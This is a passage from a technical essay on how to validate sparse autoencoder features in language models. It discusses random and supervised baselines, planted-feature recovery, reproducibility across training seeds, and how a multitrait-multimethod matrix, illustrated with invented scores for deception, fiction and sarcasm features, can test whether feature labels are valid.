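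Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores fail to show autoencoders finding more in trained networks than in random ones, not that autoencoders find nothing more. They cite work on chess-playing networks in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest this is because rare words tend to coincide with rare concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare on the board.

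### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder*: each latent keeps its random starting direction, while the encoder learns when the latent fires.
- *Frozen encoder*: each latent keeps the random pattern that activates it, while training adjusts its threshold and its direction in the decoder.
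- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity to the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The baselines score 0.87 on auto-interpretation, where trained autoencoders score 0.90. The scores are 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test). These baseline scores come from different baselines. The table shows the underlying scores for autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of a small Gemma 2 model.

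| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Guessing, or making no edit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every task. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but is barely better than no edit on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes close on causal editing but not on probing.

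The soft-frozen decoder is a weak baseline for auto-interpretation because the score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and this baseline trains its encoder in full. Freezing the encoder is a more relevant test. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. Some latents with random activation patterns still get convincing explanations, so a good score isn't enough to validate an individual latent. But the typical random pattern scored much lower than the typical learned one.

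The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A column at the limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\, r + 0.6\, v$$

where *r* is the random start and *v* is any direction at right angles to it. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a random *r* is almost at right angles to any given concept, so training can choose a *v* that nearly equals the concept's direction. The column then has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to the concept, compared with roughly 0.02 for a typical random vector. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a column has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary concept. That is correct, but a column at 0.6 could still carry a good deal of information about the concept.

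They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a column can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a concept, yet causal editing still scored 0.68. A good score therefore doesn't require close alignment, which supports their criticism of the test. But when the columns could not move at all, the score fell to between 0.55 and 0.56, so most of the advantage over making no edit depended on the small movements allowed during training.

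Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on another layer and on a Llama model, with three runs of each autoencoder. The trained autoencoder was significantly better than a baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. It is therefore too strong to say in general that the baselines match trained autoencoders, and with only three runs, a non-significant difference is poor evidence that two methods are equal. In the two additional settings, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, which is hardly better than making no edit, so it means little that the baselines came close to them.

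The probing result is the most damaging of the three, because the best single latent was nearly as accurate with random directions as with learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to chance correlations among tens of thousands of latents. They present their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". They advise anyone who proposes a new architecture to train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds, and look at the gap on each measure separately.

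### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody knows a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each activation as a sparse sum:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is a feature's direction, *b<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active, so they had the right size and sparsity. A planted feature counts as recovered if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some latent's direction.

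When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, some features occurred in about 6% of samples and others in only a few per million. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

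The way the frequencies were spread helps to explain how so few features can account for so much variance. They ran from *p*<sub>min</sub> = 10<sup>−5.5</sup> to *p*<sub>max</sub> = 10<sup>−1.2</sup>, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The features more common than some frequency *q* therefore produce this share of all occurrences:

$$\frac{p_{\max} - q}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%, so an autoencoder can rebuild most activations well while missing most features. If lies are rare in the training text, a "deception" feature is among those it is most likely to miss.

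TopK may do better because it activates exactly *k* latents for every input, whereas the other designs are more flexible. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that its success is an artefact of the simple data, because frozen versions of TopK were still competitive on real activations. This inference is doubtful, because if scores on real activations can't distinguish learned features from random ones, they can't show that TopK's features are wrong. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark whose features are correlated, as real ones probably are. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

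Every test of this kind relies on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. A design that fails such a test is unlikely to be trustworthy on real networks, but passing shows only that the design works if the assumption is true.

### Supervised features as an upper reference

Random baselines show how high a score can get without the claimed feature. To judge the remaining gap, a researcher also needs to know how high the score could get with a feature built for the task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) computed such features for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In its task, each sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John on a trip to a shop, then names John again as the giver of a book and breaks off before the recipient. The model must supply the missing name,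 here "Mary".

Earlier research on this task had found that the model relies on the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and the order of the two. For each value of these attributes, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. For a sentence in which Mary is the name that occurs once, this gives

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = E[a \mid \text{Mary}] - E[a]$$

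The edit replaces Mary with Anna in the model's activations by subtracting *u*<sub>Mary</sub> and adding *u*<sub>Anna</sub>. It succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as it does with activations copied from a real sentence about Anna.

They then made the same edits with autoencoders, changing at most two latents each time, and measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this check, an autoencoder with one latent for every full combination of names and order could get a perfect score by swapping the entire activation, without separating the names and order into different latents.

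Standard autoencoders did markedly worse than the supervised features, but newer designs, especially TopK, were competitive. They came closest when the search could use any active latent, and did less well when it had to choose latents by how closely their activity matched the name. The AxBench results showed a similar gap between detecting a concept and steering towards it. An autoencoder with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse, consistent with the frozen decoder's low causal editing score in Korznikov and colleagues' tests. Controlled edits of this kind can evidently distinguish learned directions from fixed random ones, whereas probing with one latent hardly does.

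The favourable results come from autoencoders that Makelov and colleagues trained on the task's own sentences. Standard autoencoders trained on general web text did worse. The task's sentences also follow a fixed pattern, and the researchers had to know in advance which attributes matter. For a "deception" latent, a comparable reference would be the average difference between the model's activations on lies and on truthful answers to the same questions. Like a probe, that reference may track something that merely accompanies the lies in the dataset.

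With both references, a researcher can place a latent's score between them:

$$\text{position} = \frac{\text{latent} - \text{random}}{\text{supervised} - \text{random}}$$

Suppose a "deception" latent distinguishes lies from truthful answers with an AUC of 0.80, and a supervised direction reaches 0.97. If the best latent from a randomised network reaches 0.78, the real latent is 11% of the way from the random baseline to the supervised score. If the random latent reaches only 0.55, that figure rises to 60%, although the real latent's score is the same. The random baseline has to go through the same search as the real latent, so a researcher who picked the best of 16,000 latents should compare it with the best of 16,000 random ones, not their average.

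### Whether the same latents return after retraining

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and a different random seed can lead it to learn different latents. Agreement between seeds is a form of reliability. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured it by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They matched each latent in one autoencoder with a unique partner in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings chose the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

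By this rule, two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents on a small Pythia model and 30% on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other run. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent their features are, because others can't replicate a finding about a latent that disappears on retraining, and because stable latents would let people reuse labels. When they matched the latents of two runs one to one, the average cosine similarity was about 0.80 for TopK on a Pythia model. This doesn't contradict the 42%, which is the share of latents that pass a threshold, not an average similarity. The 0.80 may be slightly too high,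 because Song and colleagues measured it with the training settings they had chosen for the best agreement. Similarity also varied widely between latents, with a mean of 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most common.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured the share of the other 95 runs in which each latent had a close match. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of these unstable latents, but it levelled off at around 8%.

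Song and colleagues found that TopK was the most consistent design, but Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found that the basic ReLU design was more consistent. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, 81% of ReLU latents were stable, though the ReLU autoencoder explained less of the variance than TopK did. The studies used different models, settings and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement.

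Similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds also needs a random baseline. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to any given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.14, so a threshold of 0.7 is far above chance. An average similarity is easier to misread. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between runs is still within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries.

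Recurrence also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which auto-interpretation had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although the latents could still get high detection scores. Retraining the autoencoder therefore gives researchers better evidence that a latent reflects something learned than scoring the same explanation again does.

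A latent can reappear in every training run and still have the wrong label. The latent that fires on "coff" might well reappear each time, but that wouldn't show that the label "coffee" was wrong. The runs also use the same data and training objective, so they can produce the same errors. Feature absorption, for example, can occur with any seed.

### Which claims low recurrence limits

A latent that appears in only one of two trained autoencoders may still capture a real pattern that the other missed. Paulo and Belrose found one such latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation had a detection score of 0.865, but the other autoencoder contained nothing similar.

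Spare capacity can also lower agreement between training runs. Song and colleagues simulated data with 80 true features and trained autoencoders with 160 latents on it. The latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. When there are more latents than features, several latents can approximate the same feature well, and different runs keep different ones.

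Gerasimov and colleagues suggest another reason. They planted 80 features in general position and 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 reliably, but the 20 in the plane had a recurrence of only about 0.25. Each run found the right region but divided it along different axes. Unstable latents in GPT-2 show a similar pattern, spanning nearly the same region from one run to another. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

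Unstable latents also affect the model's predictions less on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fire, and the predictions still degraded less. Of the explanations of unstable latents, 39% mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable ones.

How much a failure to return matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that one latent in one saved autoencoder fires on lies, a researcher can test it on new lies, and it doesn't matter whether another run would have produced the same latent. The same is true of a claim about what happens when somebody changes the model's activations along that latent's direction, because the experiment is on the model, and the autoencoder only supplied the direction. An auditor can go on using such a latent as long as nobody replaces the autoencoder. After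 retraining, the label may no longer belong to anything, and the auditor has to validate the new latents from the beginning. (Unreliable measurements also weaken correlations between scores, which the multitrait-multimethod matrix has to allow for.)

Variation between training runs most weakens claims about a single latent's identity, because another run may split that latent's region among several latents. A claim about the whole region may still hold if the region reappears in other runs.

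Claims that a model lacks a feature are almost as vulnerable. If an auditor searches one dictionary and finds no latent for concealing information from the user, the model may still have that feature, because another training run could have produced a dictionary that includes it. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, about a third of the latents in one dictionary were missing from the other eight, and each of the others presumably had latents that the first lacked. Searching several dictionaries would help, but rare features can be missing from all of them, as the planted ones were. A supervised probe trained on examples of the model concealing something does not depend on whether an autoencoder learned a latent for the concept.

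## Building a multitrait-multimethod matrix for features

A researcher checking a label such as "deception" needs evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity, and getting it requires several tests and several concepts. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) shows how to examine both in one table of correlations. Its traits are characteristics of people, such as courtesy or assertiveness, and its methods are ways of measuring them, such as questionnaires and ratings by classmates.

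### Reading Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Campbell and Fiske introduce the multitrait-multimethod matrix (MTMM) with made-up data on three traits, A, B and C, and three methods. The table shows the part for methods 1 and 2. A1 is trait A measured by method 1, and each entry is the correlation between two scores across the same group of people.

| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
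| A1 | (0.89) | | | | | |
| B1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | |
| C1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | |
| A2 | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | |
| B2 | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | |
| C2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) |

It has four kinds of entry:

- *Same trait, same method* (in brackets): the reliability of each score.
- *Same trait, different methods* (in bold): the validity values, such as 0.57 between A1 and A2.
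- *Different traits, same method*: for example, 0.51 between A1 and B1.
- *Different traits, different methods*: for example, 0.22 between A1 and B2.

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. The validity values are clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each validity value is higher than the correlations in its row and column between different traits measured by different methods.
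3. Each validity value is also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits correlate with one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

The first is evidence of convergent validity, and the other three are evidence of discriminant validity.

A1 and A2 correlate at 0.57 although they use different methods, so they probably measure something in common. A1 and B2 share neither trait nor method and correlate at only 0.22, so most of what A1 and A2 have in common is specific to trait A. A1 and B1 measure the same two traits as A1 and B2 but share a method, and they correlate at 0.51. If the tests are about equally reliable, the rise from 0.22 to 0.51 comes from the shared method, an effect called method variance.

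Method 2 has even more method variance. A2 correlates more strongly with B2 (0.68) than with A1 (0.57), so A2 fails the third requirement, which A1 meets. Campbell and Fiske think such failures are typical of psychological tests. The fourth requirement holds, because A and B are the most closely related pair throughout.

A single correlation taken from such a table can be misleading. In a study Campbell and Fiske cite, people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated at 0.64 in interviews. Most of that correlation seems to have come from the interview method rather than from a general attitude to authority. Attitudes to father and to peers, who have no authority, correlated at 0.65 in the same interviews. When a checklist measured one attitude and an interview the other, father and boss correlated at only 0.08 or 0.19.

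### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error in either score lowers the correlation between them. If *r<sub>xy</sub>* is the observed correlation and *r<sub>xx</sub>* and *r<sub>yy</sub>* are the two reliabilities, the standard correction is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

For trait A, this gives

$$\frac{0.57}{\sqrt{0.89 \times 0.93}} \approx 0.63$$

This correction estimates what the correlation would be without random error in either score. It matters more for trait C, whose scores are less reliable. C's validity value rises from 0.46 to about 0.58, so random error accounted for most of its apparent disadvantage compared with A. The correction does not remove method variance, because a shared method affects scores consistently.

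Unreliable scores can also make method variance look larger than it is. If A2 contains a lot of random error, its correlation with A1 falls, but the correlation between A1 and B1 does not. A1 may then fail the third requirement because A2 is unreliable.

The detection scores for features that van der Ben and colleagues examined had a reliability of at most 0.18 when the activating examples changed. Such a score can correlate at most about 0.42 (the square root of 0.18) with even a perfect measure of the same thing. Correcting for this unreliability means dividing the observed correlation by a small and uncertain number, which magnifies any error in it, so it is better to make the score more reliable by testing on more passages.

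### A hypothetical matrix for deception, fiction and sarcasm

In a matrix for features, the cases are features instead of people. The "trait" is how far a feature concerns a given concept. Suppose a researcher takes 200 features and scores each one for deception, fiction and sarcasm by three methods:

- *Probing*: how well the feature's activity separates texts with the concept from similar texts without it. People have labelled the texts.
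- *Steering*: how much amplifying the feature, at a strength fixed in advance, raises a language model's rating of the concept in the output.
- *Explanation match*: how well the feature's written explanation fits the concept, as rated by a language model that sees only the explanation.

Every feature therefore gets nine scores. An ordinary auto-interpretation score could not replace explanation match, because it measures how well an explanation predicts the feature's activity, not which concept the explanation describes. For example, a feature for plural nouns and one for deception could both have an auto-interpretation score of 0.9.

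All the numbers in the next table are invented. The reliabilities, in brackets, come from repeating each test with new texts, prompts or explanations.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Probing: deception | (0.92) | | | | | | | | |
| 2 Probing: fiction | 0.24 | (0.93) | | | | | | | |
| 3 Probing: sarcasm | 0.26 | 0.35 | (0.91) | | | | | | |
| 4 Steering: deception | **0.06** | 0.04 | 0.02 | (0.76) | | | | | |
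| 5 Steering: fiction | 0.03 | **0.36** | 0.11 | 0.37 | (0.78) | | | | |
| 6 Steering: sarcasm | 0.02 | 0.12 | **0.52** | 0.35 | 0.42 | (0.80) | | | |
| 7 Explanation: deception | **0.07** | 0.05 | 0.03 | **0.32** | 0.33 | 0.30 | (0.82) | | |
| 8 Explanation: fiction | 0.04 | **0.38** | 0.12 | 0.33 | **0.58** | 0.38 | 0.35 | (0.85) | |
| 9 Explanation: sarcasm | 0.02 | 0.12 | **0.51** | 0.31 | 0.37 | **0.72** | 0.37 | 0.43 | (0.84) |

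With 200 features, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{200 - 1}} \approx 0.07$$

so entries can easily be off by 0.1, and small differences between them mean little.

Sarcasm meets the requirements. Its validity values are 0.52, 0.51 and 0.72, all far above zero. Its highest correlation with another concept measured by a different method is 0.38, in the comparison of steering with explanation match, where its validity value is 0.72. Even its lowest validity value, 0.51, is higher than all its correlations with other concepts measured by the same method, though the largest of these, 0.43, is only about one standard error lower. The pattern across concepts is also consistent, since fiction and sarcasm are always the most closely related pair, perhaps because neither is meant literally.

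Deception fails because what the steering and explanation scores agree on is not specific to deception. Steering scores for deception have a correlation of 0.32 with explanation scores for deception, but also 0.33 with those for fiction and 0.31 with those for sarcasm. A researcher who had only the deception scores would find a correlation more than four standard errors above zero and might report that the two methods agree about which features concern deception.

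The overlap between different concepts is much stronger between steering and explanation match, which share a judge, than between either of them and probing, which uses texts that people have labelled. The judge probably gives somewhat high ratings on all three concepts to anything involving dialogue or drama. It is less likely that the concepts themselves are related, for instance because many stories contain liars, since probing for deception would then also correlate with steering for fiction, and that correlation is only 0.03. The researcher can test whether the judge is the cause by using a different one for either steering or explanation match. If the 0.32 correlation then disappears, it was due to method variance.

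Fiction is in between. It meets the first two requirements, but probing and steering for fiction correlate at 0.36, while steering for fiction correlates at 0.37 with steering for deception and at 0.42 with steering for sarcasm. Many established psychological measures would show a similar pattern.

The matrix also doesn't show why probing and steering disagree about deception. Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for why two methods might fail to converge: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The third is plausible for features, because the features that detect deceit in a text may differ from those that produce it. The researcher might then need two labels, one for each role.

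### Choosing which features to include

The correlations depend heavily on which 200 features the researcher picks. In a random sample of latents, almost none would relate to deception, fiction or sarcasm, so most scores would be close to zero and a few unusual latents would determine the results. If the researcher instead took the 200 latents that best detect deception, their probing scores for deception would barely differ, and this restriction of range would lower the correlations with the other methods. Campbell and Fiske warn that restriction of range is most damaging when it affects some traits more than others.

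Mixing clear examples of each concept causes a different problem. If a third of the features are textbook cases of deception, a third of fiction and a third of sarcasm, a feature that scores high on one concept will usually score low on the others. The concepts will correlate negatively because of how the researcher chose the features. The validity values will also be inflated, because even a crude test can tell extreme cases apart.

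A better sample would include features with strong, weak and no connection to each concept, and some connected to more than one. The researcher should find these features without using the nine scores, for example by searching a separate collection of texts. The researcher should also remove near-duplicates before scoring, because 200 latents that include 50 near-copies of one another provide less information than 200 distinct ones, and the standard error of 0.07 would be too small.

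The cases in a matrix can also be variations of a prompt. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave two personality questionnaires to 18 language models, with 1,250 prompt variations for each model. They required the correlations between matching traits to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. By that standard, sarcasm in the invented matrix would just pass, with a difference of 0.42, and deception would fail, with 0.02. The study is a precedent for applying the matrix to language models, but it tests their answers, not their internal features. The two questionnaires are also similar methods, since both ask the model to rate descriptions of itself.

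### Judging one feature by its profile

The matrix tests the scoring methods on a whole group of features, so it can't settle whether any one label is right. For that, the researcher looks at the feature's own nine scores. The scales differ, so it helps to express each score as the number of standard deviations above the average of the 200 features. Here are two more invented examples:

| Feature | Method | Deception | Fiction | Sarcasm |
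|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "sarcasm" | Probing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| | Steering | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| | Explanation match | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Labelled "deception" | Probing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| | Steering | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| | Explanation match | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The feature labelled "sarcasm" scores high on sarcasm by every method and near average on every other trait. The explanation score is weak evidence for the label, because the label is a short version of the explanation and the two are bound to match. The probing and steering scores are stronger evidence because they could have failed to match the label.

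The feature labelled "deception" scores 1.7 standard deviations above average at steering towards deception, but it scores almost as high for fiction and sarcasm, and probing finds no sign of any of the three. The deception steering score would look like a success if it were reported alone. Given the other results, "dramatic dialogue" might be a better label.

Reliability determines how large a gap between two scores has to be. With reliabilities of 0.76 for deception and 0.78 for fiction, the difference between the two steering scores has a standard error of about

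$$\sqrt{(1 - 0.76) + (1 - 0.78)} \approx 0.68$$

so the gap between 1.7 and 1.5 is negligible. For the feature labelled "sarcasm", the gap between 2.1 and 0.4 is about two and a half standard errors.

The results for the group also affect how much to trust a feature's profile. If a third feature scored high only on deception, by both steering and explanation match, the researcher should still repair the tests before trusting its profile, beginning with the shared judge, because the matrix gave no evidence that those scores measure deception in particular.

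### Interpretability and steering in 90 autoencoders

The largest comparison so far of two kinds of task score is by Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026). They trained 90 sparse autoencoders, one for each combination of three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 latents, of which 50 to 820 were active at a time.

They averaged two scores over 100 latents for each autoencoder. The interpretability score was SAEBench's auto-interpretation score, with 14 test passages for each latent. The steering score was AxBench's combined score, with six strengths to choose from and five test instructions.

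Across all 90 autoencoders, Kendall's tau between the two averages was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so more interpretable autoencoders tended to steer somewhat better. The association varied with the number of active latents, as the middle column of the next table shows. Each row covers only 15 autoencoders.

| Active latents per token | Tau, all latents | Tau, after selecting latents for steering |
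|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| About 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Only the value of 0.54 is statistically significant. The average tau over the six levels is 0.17, with an interval that just includes zero. Some of the overall association may therefore come from sparsity, if sparser autoencoders do better on both measures. This is consistent with another analysis in the paper, in which autoencoders that reconstructed the activations more accurately, as less sparse ones usually do, tended to score lower on interpretability (tau of about −0.4) and on steering (about −0.2).

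Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. They amplified each latent after the words "From my experience," and measured the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}$$

Each *p* is the highest probability the model gives any token. A large change in either direction marks a latent as promising. They tested several sets of these latents for each autoencoder and kept the set that steered best. This more than doubled the average steering score in all three models, such as from 0.133 to 0.328 in the smaller Gemma model. Tau between interpretability and the new steering scores was 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

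After the selection, the interpretability scores are still averages over the original 100 latents, most of which the selection discarded, so the new coefficient relates the interpretability of an autoencoder's ordinary latents to how well its best ones steer. The abstract says the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishes once the best features are selected, but the coefficient doesn't show whether, among the latents that steer well, the more interpretable ones steer better or worse.

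In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, Wang and colleagues instead compared interpretability with the percentage by which selection improved steering, and tau was −0.07. Percentage gains tend to be larger for autoencoders with low initial scores, and these were on average the less interpretable ones, so that coefficient was probably too low. Using the steering scores themselves was an improvement.

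Restriction of range does not seem to explain the fall from 0.30 to 0.08. The researchers kept only the best latents, but all 90 autoencoders remained in the comparison, with the same spread of interpretability scores. The spread of steering scores seems to have grown. The averages for the five designs in the three models ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 before selection and from 0.14 to 0.52 afterwards. Restriction of range would be a concern if somebody correlated the two scores across the selected latents alone.

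Unreliable steering scores are a more plausible explanation. Some of the selected sets contained only a handful of latents, so luck affects their averages more than it affects an average over 100. Keeping the best of several sets increases the effect of luck. The intervals around 0.30 and 0.08 also overlap, and the paper doesn't test whether the two coefficients differ. The association may be weaker for the best latents, but it's too early to say that it is absent.

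### Why these correlations do not validate a label

A validity value for "deception" has to compare two measures of how much each feature concerns deception. Wang and colleagues compared two measures of how well autoencoders perform, regardless of what their latents are about. If every latent labelled "deception" in all 90 autoencoders actually responded to dialogue, the more interpretable autoencoders could still steer better, and tau could even be 1. If every label were correct but the autoencoders were almost equally good, chance would decide their ranking and tau would be close to 0.

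The comparison also includes no second concept, so it cannot show discriminant validity. In the matrix, it would be a single correlation between two methods of measuring one trait, general quality.

Results for single latents bear more directly on the question about labels. Wang and colleagues plotted interpretability scores against steering scores for individual latents and found that highly interpretable ones ranged from useless to excellent at steering. When they steered with only the most interpretable tenth, the average steering score fell by 35% in one model and 19% in another, and rose by 10% in the third. Part of the mismatch probably arises because the latents that best detect a concept are often poor at producing it. Random error must also contribute, since each latent's interpretability score depends on 14 passages and its steering score on five answers.

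The wording of the explanations may also make the two scores diverge. One latent, explained as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", has an interpretability score of only 0.57 but a steering score of 1.32 out of 2, and the paper presents it as useful but hard to explain. With the latent amplified, the model wrote about a shop opening in a new location. A judge could find "actions or processes" in nearly any text, so this vague explanation makes a high steering rating easy to get. It also makes the latent's activity hard to predict. Because both scores use the same explanation, vague wording can lower the interpretability score and raise the steering score, even if the latent is no better at steering than most.

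### A matrix with one concept and two seeds

Mechanistic Validity includes a table for sparse autoencoder features under the heading "MTMM Matrix". Its rows and columns are an autoencoder trained from seed A, another trained from seed B, probing, and weight analysis, which looks for a feature's direction in the model's own weights. The table lists "low-moderate Jaccard" for the comparison between the two seeds and a question mark for every other comparison. The Jaccard index is the number of features found in both sets divided by the number found in either.

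The empty cells are a fair criticism of the field, but the project's claim that no comparisons across methods exist is too strong. Makelov and colleagues, for example, compared latents with supervised directions for names in GPT-2 Small. But even a complete version of this table would not be a multitrait-multimethod matrix, because it has only one trait. It could show whether probing and autoencoders find the same "deception" direction, but not whether that direction differs from the one for fiction.

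The one result it contains, agreement between two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights, is also in the wrong place. This agreement is a form of reliability, so it should go in brackets on the diagonal. Mechanistic Validity counts it as evidence about both reliability and convergent validity.

Retraining is still a harder test than scoring the same latent again on new texts, and Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as parts of a continuum. The choice between these two tests affects the correction for unreliability. In the invented matrix, probing and steering for sarcasm correlate at 0.52, and correcting with the reliabilities in the table raises this to 0.61. If steering scores had a reliability of only 0.50 when the researcher matched latents across retrained autoencoders, the corrected correlation would be 0.77. A researcher who reports a corrected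 value should therefore say what changed between the repeated measurements.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "MTMM matrix" for a table that sorts nine measures of language models' outputs by trait and method but contains no correlations.

### Related concepts and overlapping methods

A matrix can only separate a concept from the others in it. Even if deception is distinct from fiction and sarcasm, the features might still be about hostility or persuasion, which nobody measured. Campbell and Fiske compare this limit to the impossibility of proving that something doesn't exist. They recommend including at least two traits that should be unrelated, to make the results easier to interpret. Deception, fiction and sarcasm are a demanding set because all three involve saying what isn't so. Adding a concept such as weather would help, because any correlation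 between deception and weather is more likely to come from the methods.

Fully independent methods are just as hard to find. In the invented example, probing uses the same latents as steering, and the explanations come from passages that may resemble the probing texts. This overlap can raise every correlation between two methods, including the validity values. Campbell and Fiske therefore put more weight on how far a validity value exceeds the neighbouring correlations than on its size. In practice, they expect to find only evidence of "relative validity".

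The four requirements also don't specify how much higher one correlation must be than another. Later researchers tried to replace them with statistical models that split each score into a trait, a method and random error. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the model closest to the original idea often fails to produce a solution, or produces an impossible one, such as a negative variance, even on data simulated to fit it. Simpler versions are more stable but make stronger assumptions about the methods, and experts disagree about which to use.

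Marsh and colleagues keep the four requirements but change how researchers apply them. Where possible, they measure each combination of trait and method with several items, and use those items to estimate correlations free of random error. They call these latent correlations, a term unrelated to an autoencoder's latents. They then test each requirement by calculating the difference between the relevant correlations and its standard error.

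Their example uses data on 18,047 school students in four countries, with five traits, such as interest and self-confidence, measured in each of five subjects. The subjects take the place of methods. Measures of the same trait in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average. This was 0.28 higher than the correlation between different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than between different traits in the same subject. With so many students, even this very small difference is statistically significant.

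They also give traits and methods equal status. A difference between methods may be worth studying in itself, just as a student's attitude to physics may matter as much as their general level of interest. Likewise, disagreement between probing and steering may be a finding about the model rather than a flaw in the tests, for example if some features consistently detect sarcasm without producing it.

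The approach would suit features well, because a researcher can repeat almost any test. The researcher could split the probing texts and the steering prompts into three sets each, and have three different models write and rate the explanations. This would give three versions of each of the nine scores. Steering would take the most computing time. Wang and colleagues needed about 15 hours on two graphics processors, and about $5 for the judge, to score 100 latents in a model with 2 billion parameters. At that rate, one round of steering for 200 features would take about 30 hours. The same texts would work for all three concepts, since only the ratings differ.

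## Deciding how much validation a use requires

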